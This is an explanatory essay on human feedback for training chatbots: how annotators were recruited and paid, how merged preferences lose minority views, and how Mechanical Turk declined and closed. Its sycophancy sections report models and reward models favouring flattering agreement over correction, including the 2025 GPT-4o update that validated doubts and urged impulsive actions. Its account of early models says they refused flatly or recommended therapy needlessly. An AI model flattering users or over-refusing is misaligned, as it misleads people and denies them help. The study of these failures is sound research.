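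To train Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues recruited partly on Mechanical Turk, from workers in the United States with the "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced some 80 per cent of the early data. The team read their conversations with the model and kept the workers who wrote well and raised varied subjects. It hired others through Upwork, and each source supplied about half of the regular group.

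Mechanical Turk paid workers by the task and Upwork paid them by the hour, which affected how they worked. The regular group had about the same number of workers from each platform, but those from Mechanical Turk produced 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage workers paid by the hour to have very careful conversations.

Workers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. The team mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

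The team did not select workers by agreement, which can be misleading for open conversation. When workers reviewed one another's choices, those who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to compare. Gold questions were also a poor fit, because they suit tasks in which everyone sees the same items, and here each worker created a new conversation.

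The team assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Its checks gave this little support, since workers' scores as reviewers did not match the researchers' opinion of their conversations. But those scores were unreliable, so the assumption may still have been right.

In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and were told to choose the more harmful of the two, which kept the conversation moving in a bad direction. As a result, the reward model was trained on few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, a problem the team had not foreseen. A flat refusal could score highly for harmlessness, and some early models recommended therapy whenever a user sounded unhappy.

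### Extension, evidence and authority

Agreement with researchers is a good test of annotators only if the annotators' job is to judge as the researchers would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what that job is. Annotators might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they might have authority to decide how the model should behave.

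A difficult pair from the project on summaries shows the difference. A woman wrote on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having problems with her bridal party. Summary A mentioned both subjects but said, not quite accurately, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

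If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the right answer is whichever summary the researchers would choose, and the researchers can overrule all seven annotators. If annotators supply evidence, the vote is a reason for the researchers to reconsider, and its strength depends on what the annotators know. When the question is what readers in general prefer, the researchers should keep the split because it is useful information. If annotators have authority and decide by majority, A wins even if the researchers still think B is better.

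Coyne thinks annotators could have such authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to accept their decisions. It would then make no sense to dismiss annotators for disagreeing with the researchers, or to treat disagreement as a sign of bad work.

Coyne doesn't classify the 2017 project, but its instructions fit the category of extension. The researchers decided what the robot should do and told contractors how to recognise it. The contractors also supplied simple facts, such as whether a ship had been shot. Coyne allows for combining the two roles when the designers themselves want to know the facts.

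The summary project is a clearer case of extension, since Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and kept annotators who agreed with them. But they also learned from the annotators, who, in a test on news articles, preferred the first three sentences of an article to the summary published with it. The surprised researchers reread 20 cases in which the preference was strong. In 13, the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

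Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and two of their four tests for candidates measured agreement with those preferences. Asking candidates which groups they understood is better suited to gathering evidence, because it can identify people with knowledge that the researchers may lack. Coyne regards this difference as a minor inconsistency. He also complains that an instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves annotators unsure whose standards to apply. That is a little unfair, because the full instructions define all three words with examples and explain how to weigh them. But they also tell annotators to use their best judgement, so some uncertainty remains.

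Coyne puts Anthropic's project in the category of evidence. Anthropic screened workers for thoughtfulness rather than agreement with the researchers, and its instructions let them interpret the main terms for themselves. The team hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", although about 20 workers had supplied most of the early data. It also discussed difficult cases with its regular workers every day. Coyne argues that this mixed the researchers' opinions with the independent judgements they wanted, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

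None of the four projects gave annotators authority. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that their contractors were the right source of preferences. Among the 19 contractors who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each. OpenAI's customers came mostly from a waiting list that had begun with its employees.

Coyne argues that people can have authority over a company that hires them and can dismiss them, just as governments create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. The comparison works only if the company commits itself in advance. Without that commitment, Coyne warns, a company could present a model's behaviour as the annotators' choice while keeping control of the result.

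Coyne recommends asking different people different questions. A company can reasonably decide whether its chatbot sounds formal or cheerful, but it should ask people with the relevant knowledge whether a medicine dose is correct. To judge whether a word is offensive, it needs to know what the wider community thinks. Coyne would give a representative group authority over how a chatbot handles political controversies. The same approach could apply to later methods that train on comparisons without a reward model. Somebody would still have to decide how much each group's answers count when they conflict. Coyne suggests choosing among the same three roles for that decision too, which leaves open who chooses.

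## What is lost when preferences are merged, 2022 to 2026

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when annotators want different things. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to a prompt and 45 per cent prefer answer B, and none of them is being careless. The scores fit these choices best when they predict that A wins 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that happens when

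r_A − r_B = log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20.

This gap records the split accurately, but the reinforcement learning that follows exaggerates it. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, the behaviour with the highest average reward multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the model gives both answers equally often before training, a β of 0.1 produces odds of 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 88 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.05, which Stiennon and colleagues used for their summaries, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. Only a β of 1 would keep the split at 55 to 45. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. But if the same people are in the minority on many prompts, they will rarely get the answer they want.

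Strength of preference is lost even before the choices are merged, because someone who slightly prefers A and someone who badly needs B each supply one choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are in this group, and mentioning the grant lowers usefulness by one point for each of them but raises it by 20 points for each poorer student. Mentioning it would raise average usefulness by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80 per cent of the comparisons would favour leaving it out, so the chatbot would learn not to mention it.

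### Reward learning as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income. They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's pairwise wins. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data as closely as it can, the number of wins it predicts for each answer equals the number that answer actually had. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins.

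Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3 to 2 |
| A against C | A wins 3 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 5 to 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the reward model ranks B first because B has seven wins in total and A has six. Fitting the formula to these 15 choices gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model predicts that B would beat A 58 per cent of the time, although B won only 40 per cent of their comparisons. If β is 0.1 and the model being trained starts out equally likely to give each option, it would give B about 95 per cent of the time after training.

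That result can be defended, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank A last. If a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, B scores seven and A six. But the three people who put A first might strongly prefer it, while the other two might like all three answers almost equally. A would then be much better for the group, even though the rankings would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons of this kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about populations that differ in welfare but produce identical data.

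The effect of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without it, A beats B by 3 to 2, so a developer can change the winner by adding an answer that had no chance of winning. Annotators can change the winner too. If two of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to five wins and A would come first with six. Contractors paid to compare answers rarely know how others are voting, and may not care which answer wins. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products would have more reason to manipulate the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learning method, Median-of-MLEs, that makes such manipulation less worthwhile.

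Some theorists are less worried about majorities losing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. Every recorded result is then 1 to 0, so an answer that beats all its rivals must also have the most wins. Developers often buy only one judgement per pair, but one person's choice may not match what most people would have chosen.

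Merging also does little harm when annotators' values differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. The harm comes from differences that affect some answers more than others, as differences in income do for answers about the Pell Grant.

### How far the result can fall below the best average

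Comparisons carry some information about strength of feeling if people's choices are slightly random. Someone who barely cares will pick A and B about equally often, while someone who cares a lot will nearly always pick the same one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value a training method can still lose. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own values. A number, here called s, sets how consistently people's choices follow their values.

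Distortion measures the loss. It is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half of what they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose s is 5, and 20 per cent of people value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses its favourite, and the majority leans only slightly the other way, so every comparison splits almost exactly in half. With one comparison from each person, no method could identify the minority's favourite, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

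In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

when there are many possible answers and each person makes one comparison. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
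|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators make the problem worse, because a person who always picks the better answer, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how much better it is.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible figure in every row. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF can do far worse than the figures in the last column when the trained model must stay close to the starting model. An answer's score depends on which other answers it was compared with, and most comparisons may have been against a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. RLHF must then choose among the remaining answers using scores that are a poor guide to how they compare with one another.

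These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much real users have lost. The method with the better guarantee also isn't always the better choice. In the example with five people, Nash learning would pick A even if the rankings were evenly spaced and B was worth more to the group.

### Whose opinions the models matched

A model might take on the opinions of the contractors who supply its comparisons. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score takes account of the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than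 "not at all" does.

| Group | davinci, before feedback training | text-davinci-003, after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

OpenAI's untuned model matched moderates and people with low incomes best, while its feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals and people with high incomes best. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than the untuned model for every group in the table, including liberals. The main reason seems to be that it typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, while people in every group disagreed among themselves. The exaggeration in the 55-to-45 example would have this effect, though the study could not separate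 it from other differences in how OpenAI trained the two models.

The shift wasn't inevitable, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the untuned ones. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models best matched groups resembling the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, but did not conclude that the contractors had caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match slightly, but by about the same amount for most groups, so the gaps between groups remained.

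These models are now several generations old, and choosing an option in a poll differs from answering a user's question. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied conversations instead in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 models about subjects the participants chose, often controversial ones. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale.

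The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall positions, Mistral-7b was seven places higher among people in Africa, and LLaMA-7b was seven places lower among people in Asia. Tastes also differed among people who had asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of participants, found each group's favourite model and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, compared with groups of 100 representative participants, groups of 100 white participants picked models that did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white.

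Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. PRISM's sample is also limited, since all the participants spoke English and most were white, Western and educated.

### Flattery learned from raters

Merging can also preserve a bias that most annotators share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a bias in the comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic's assistant. Sycophancy here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false claim. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then measured how well each feature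 predicted the annotators' choices.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won, though no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Because annotators rewarded both agreement and truthfulness, a model could learn to flatter users when the two conflicted.

To test such cases, the team wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering reply higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was demanding because the team had picked each flattering reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who saw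 the explained corrections also tended to prefer them to the flattering replies, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, they were misled by persuasive writing rather than by flattery.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while others did not. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so human feedback was only part of the cause.

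*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, measures whether people prefer more agreeable replies. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so the researchers used a language model to judge whether each claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the language model judged agreement appropriate.

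But the datasets behind this average differ widely. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Flattery seems to depend on who is choosing and what they are told to look for, so developers can reduce it by collecting comparisons differently.

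Users' ratings caused a public failure in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released it after users in trials responded well.

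In this case the people giving the ratings were the ones being flattered. They could rate a reply as soon as they read it, but might not regret following its advice until much later, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

Models are still sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief an average of 63.7 per cent of the time after the user had merely stated an opinion.

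### Changing how preferences combine

Returning to the 55-to-45 split, and assuming that everyone cares equally, different rules would give people their preferred answer this often:

| Rule | People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| RLHF with a β of 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 54% |
| Give each answer in proportion to its support | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
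| Do the best for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each person the answer they prefer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fairer lottery satisfies slightly fewer people overall. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes other conflicts between voting rules. One rule might always choose an answer that beats every rival, another might resist manipulation, and a third might ignore near-copies of the same answer. Developers have to decide which of these properties matter most. Several methods, including Nash learning, make the choice of rule explicit, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

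Scoring different questions separately gives better results than merging them. In Anthropic's data, some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested whether each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one when given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

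| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the researchers judged replies by the low end of that range. A reply that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide range, so its low end is poor. This method nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered helpfulness by two points. It did not require telling the model which instructions an annotator had followed. The team tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Judging by the low end also gives a lot of weight to whoever dislikes an answer most, which is useful for dangerous requests but less so for matters of taste.

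Separate scores also let a developer change the balance between goals later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that training on one fixed set of weights narrows a model's answers to ones that suit those weights. It explains why RLHF often works well when the goal is clear and stays the same.

**Personalisation.** The apparently ideal result in the last row of the earlier table requires knowing what each person wants. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per user and takes account of the groups each user belongs to, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix. With its own best mix, that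 group would have been 28 per cent better off than under Nash learning, but only 8 per cent better off than under the new method.

Coffee is an easy case for personalisation because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else and there are no facts to get wrong. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Personalisation is therefore useful for choosing a tone or level of detail, but it is a poor way to decide whether to correct a user's mistake, and it can't settle whether a chatbot should help with something that could harm other people.

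### Public input, written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, people choose a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge answers in place of human annotators. Coyne reports that in early studies, AI feedback was much cheaper than human feedback and did about as well or better on benchmarks.

The experiments on flattery give some direct evidence that instructions help. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that Claude 2's reward model judged with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers, which partly corrected a bias it had picked up from its training data.

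Badly chosen principles can make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a version whose judge played down these values. The team had looked for values likely to cause problems, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

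Written principles still involve merging. Coyne points out that a model draws on the text from its early training to decide what a word such as "harmful" means. That text contains many people's views, in proportions that nobody chose. But principles are much easier to inspect than a large set of comparisons. Anyone who reads "be supportive" can ask what happens when the user is wrong, and the developer can rewrite the rule without hiring annotators again.

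The method can concentrate power even further because the developer usually writes the principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes them instead. Coyne thinks this could give the principles some democratic authority, but that argument concerns legitimacy and doesn't show that the answers would be better. PRISM's simulations suggest that the group's size and make-up would matter a great deal. The group would also need a rule for settling disagreements, which raises the problem of voting again.

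### The case for one accountable developer

Some developers might reasonably object that a product needs one policy, because a chatbot can't both answer a dangerous question and refuse it, and a company can't hold a vote on every reply. Coyne also argues for leaving some decisions with the developer, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product replies and someone should be responsible if the product causes harm. If annotators or the public made the decisions, they and the company could blame each other.

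The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update partly supports this defence. One company was in charge, so it could admit the mistake and start reversing it within three days. But it had also been able to release the update despite its testers' doubts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

The objection holds for dangerous requests, because letting each user choose would defeat the purpose of having a rule. It is weaker for political controversies, which Coyne would leave to a representative group.

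A single policy can also give different answers to different groups, as the one Brodkey and colleagues tested does, and a developer can take responsibility for it just as easily. A developer can have one policy and still record who made which choices. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how individuals disagreed before deciding how to combine their views. A developer that has discarded this information can still take the blame for a bad result, but it may not be able to tell who was hurt.

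## How labelling work changed and Mechanical Turk closed, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic collected comparisons for their first assistants, they found some annotators through open marketplaces and others through labelling companies. Over the next four years, more of the work went to these companies, which recruit, train and supervise annotators. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had done most of this themselves.

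### Managed firms and their annotators

Some annotation firms work much like call centres. For *A.I. Is Learning From Humans. Many Humans.* (2019), Cade Metz of the New York Times visited the Indian offices of iMerit, where one employee marked polyps in colonoscopy videos so that software could learn to find them. Staff earned $150 to $200 a month, and an executive said that each brought in $800 to $1,000. At 40 hours a week, their pay comes to about $1 an hour, less than the median worker's $1.77 in the Mechanical Turk logs. But a dollar buys more in India than in the United States, and a salary also covers the time between tasks.

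In Kenya, the material that workers labelled could itself be harmful. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), an investigation for Time, reports that OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama in late 2021 to label passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse, so that it could train a model to detect them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the annotators took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, supervisors and quality checkers, and that annotators could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

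The annotators said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or one every eight minutes or so. Annotators also told Perrigo that the work had disturbed them and that the counselling did not help enough. Sama said they could see therapists whenever they wanted. OpenAI, which had chosen the material, said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

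Krista Pawloski, an organiser with Turkopticon, recalls in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article published by In These Times, that moderation tasks also exposed many crowdworkers to hundreds of upsetting images, including beheadings. Workers could return such a task, but they had no employer to ask for counselling.

Google gets many ratings of its models' answers through contractors such as GlobalLogic. Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's pay in the United States started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters" with specialist knowledge. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, although a task could involve checking the facts in an answer of about 500 words. Other raters saw violent or sexual content without warning. Google replied that its suppliers employed the raters, and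 that ratings helped measure its systems but did not directly change them. Such measurements can still influence which version of a model a company releases, so Google probably understated how much the ratings matter.

### Specialists, advertised rates and unpaid time

As chatbots improved, developers needed annotators who could tell a correct proof or diagnosis from a plausible one. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) contrasts Mechanical Turk, where a HIT paid a few cents, with newer firms that sell selected workforces and expert annotation. Scale AI, for example, began by labelling images for self-driving cars and later recruited writers and specialists through a platform called Outlier. Much of what it sold was organised human labour, yet in June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, valuing it at roughly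 $29 billion.

Surge AI sells a similar service, and Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals. In October 2025 Mercor announced that it paid over 30,000 contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. Divided equally, the daily total is about $50 each, or 35 minutes of work at the average rate. Some contractors may have worked full days while others had nothing to do, so the hourly figure doesn't show what a typical contractor earned in a month.

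An advertised rate can also leave out time spent on training, entrance tests or waiting for a project. Suppose a contractor earns $25 an hour for ten hours of paid tasks, after three unpaid hours of training and two of waiting. The real rate is

$25 × 10 / (10 + 3 + 2) = $16.67.

If the project ends after five paid hours, the effective rate falls to $12.50 an hour, because the unpaid time is spread over fewer paid hours. Short projects can therefore pay poorly even when the rate for paid hours is good.

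Workers have also described losing pay for tasks they had finished. In 2023, Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato of the Washington Post interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, another platform owned by Scale. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Scale replied that delays and interruptions were extremely rare. The interviews can't show how common the problem was, since people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The logs that Hara and colleagues analysed gave a much firmer basis for estimating pay on Mechanical Turk.

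### How many crowdworkers used language models

Open platforms had another problem after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because workers could paste a requester's instructions into a chatbot and submit its reply. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often this happened. Around 1 June 2023 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They paid $1 a summary and expected each to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in an acceptable answer every minute would earn $60 an hour.

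General-purpose detectors worked poorly on such short texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier for this task. Their examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before chatbots were common. Their examples of machine writing were 320 summaries that they had generated by giving ChatGPT the task's own instructions. The classifier was 99 per cent accurate on examples it had not seen, and 97 per cent accurate when the abstracts were also new to it.

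The researchers then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers.

| How sure the classifier had to be | Summaries counted as machine-written | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 46% | 31% to 61% |
| 98% | 15 | 33% | 20% to 45% |

The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which gave them a partial check. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. The other 41 involved some pasting, but workers often pasted phrases from the abstract, so pasting was suspicious only when the text was new. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, the classifier marked ten as machine-written.

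Five correct results are weak evidence, however, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of honest writers would still get all five right about one time in 20. Nobody knew which workers had used a chatbot, and the classifier could not distinguish workers who had asked for a complete summary from those who had written a draft and asked ChatGPT to polish it. Veselovsky and colleagues had also picked a task that was tedious for people and easy for language models. News reports later said that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk's workers used AI, but the study supports that figure only for summaries written by a few dozen people.

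A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30 per cent of workers on Prolific, a platform that specialises in research participants, used a language model for the same kind of task. A second experiment, with 720 people, tested countermeasures such as asking workers not to use chatbots or disabling copy and paste. These cut estimated use by about half, but workers who were asked to avoid language models left more of the essential information out of their summaries.

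By 2025, suspected use of language models was far more common among survey participants on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy, all with approval rates above 98 per cent. They recorded typing, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and looked for answers that a model seemed to have helped write. The share of suspected users ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Participants on both platforms received $1.25 for a five-minute survey, so a difference in pay does not explain the gap.

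Xu and Malkin had no ground truth either. They had hoped to get some from a pilot study, in which they told some of 88 student volunteers to use a language model and others not to. But the students behaved differently from people on the platforms. Some pasted in the model's replies, several paragraphs long, without shortening them. Even so, the gap between the platforms is too large to dismiss as an effect of the detection method, which was the same for both.

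Countermeasures also worked differently on the two platforms. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people to avoid AI and found no suspected use among them. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste instead, and the quality of the answers fell. Blocking pasting may stop some workers from using a chatbot without making them willing to write a careful answer.

Other evidence suggests the problem was widespread but uneven. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more machine-written answers in those conducted after 2022. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for free text reported seeing such answers. The other 56 may have had honest workers or may not have noticed. Twenty-five of the 44 had excluded suspect answers, and six had kept some in their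 data without marking them.

The older methods of quality control offer little protection against workers who use language models. The models can pass ordinary attention checks, and a worker can pass a gold question by pasting in a model's correct answer. A high approval rate may include machine-written work that past requesters failed to spot. Votes also become less useful, because three workers who ask the same chatbot supply in effect one opinion, which the requester could buy directly for much less. With three workers per item, if 46 per cent of workers used the same model, at least two of the three answers would come from it on 44 per cent of items. If 80 per cent used it, the figure would be 90 per cent.

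### Models as annotators and the people still hired

In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for classifying tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of what a crowdworker's label cost.

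Trained research assistants had supplied the ground truth for this comparison, so people still decided what counted as correct. In another early test, Petter Törnberg asked GPT-4 to guess from a tweet whether an American politician was a Democrat or a Republican, and it did better than both experts and crowdworkers. Politicians' party affiliations are on public record, which makes the result easier to interpret. But Veselovsky and colleagues also cited research in which language models did poorly on various labelling tasks.

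Models have improved a lot since then. The 2026 audit of ImageNet found that they can now label images better than crowdworkers who have had little training, but that trained people can still improve on the models' labels.

Amazon sold a service based on this division of labour. *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, describes how a customer can have software process documents or images and send people only the predictions it is least confident about, plus a random sample. Suppose a model is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 photographs. Paying three people two cents each per photograph to check the other 1,000 costs $60, instead of $600 for the whole set. The random sample can catch mistakes the model made confidently, which nobody would otherwise check.

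Developers also still need people to judge specialised work and to say what they want as people. A survey of attitudes to drones is worthless if a language model answers it, however sensibly, because the researcher wants to know what people think. Models have most clearly replaced paid answers to the simple, checkable questions on which Mechanical Turk was founded.

### The closure

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two steps. It first announced that the platform would take no new customers from 30 July 2026. Amazon told visitors to the site that "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." AWS calls this stage "maintenance", meaning that existing customers can keep using the service but it gets no new features. On 5 July, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Amazon would probably retire the platform soon.

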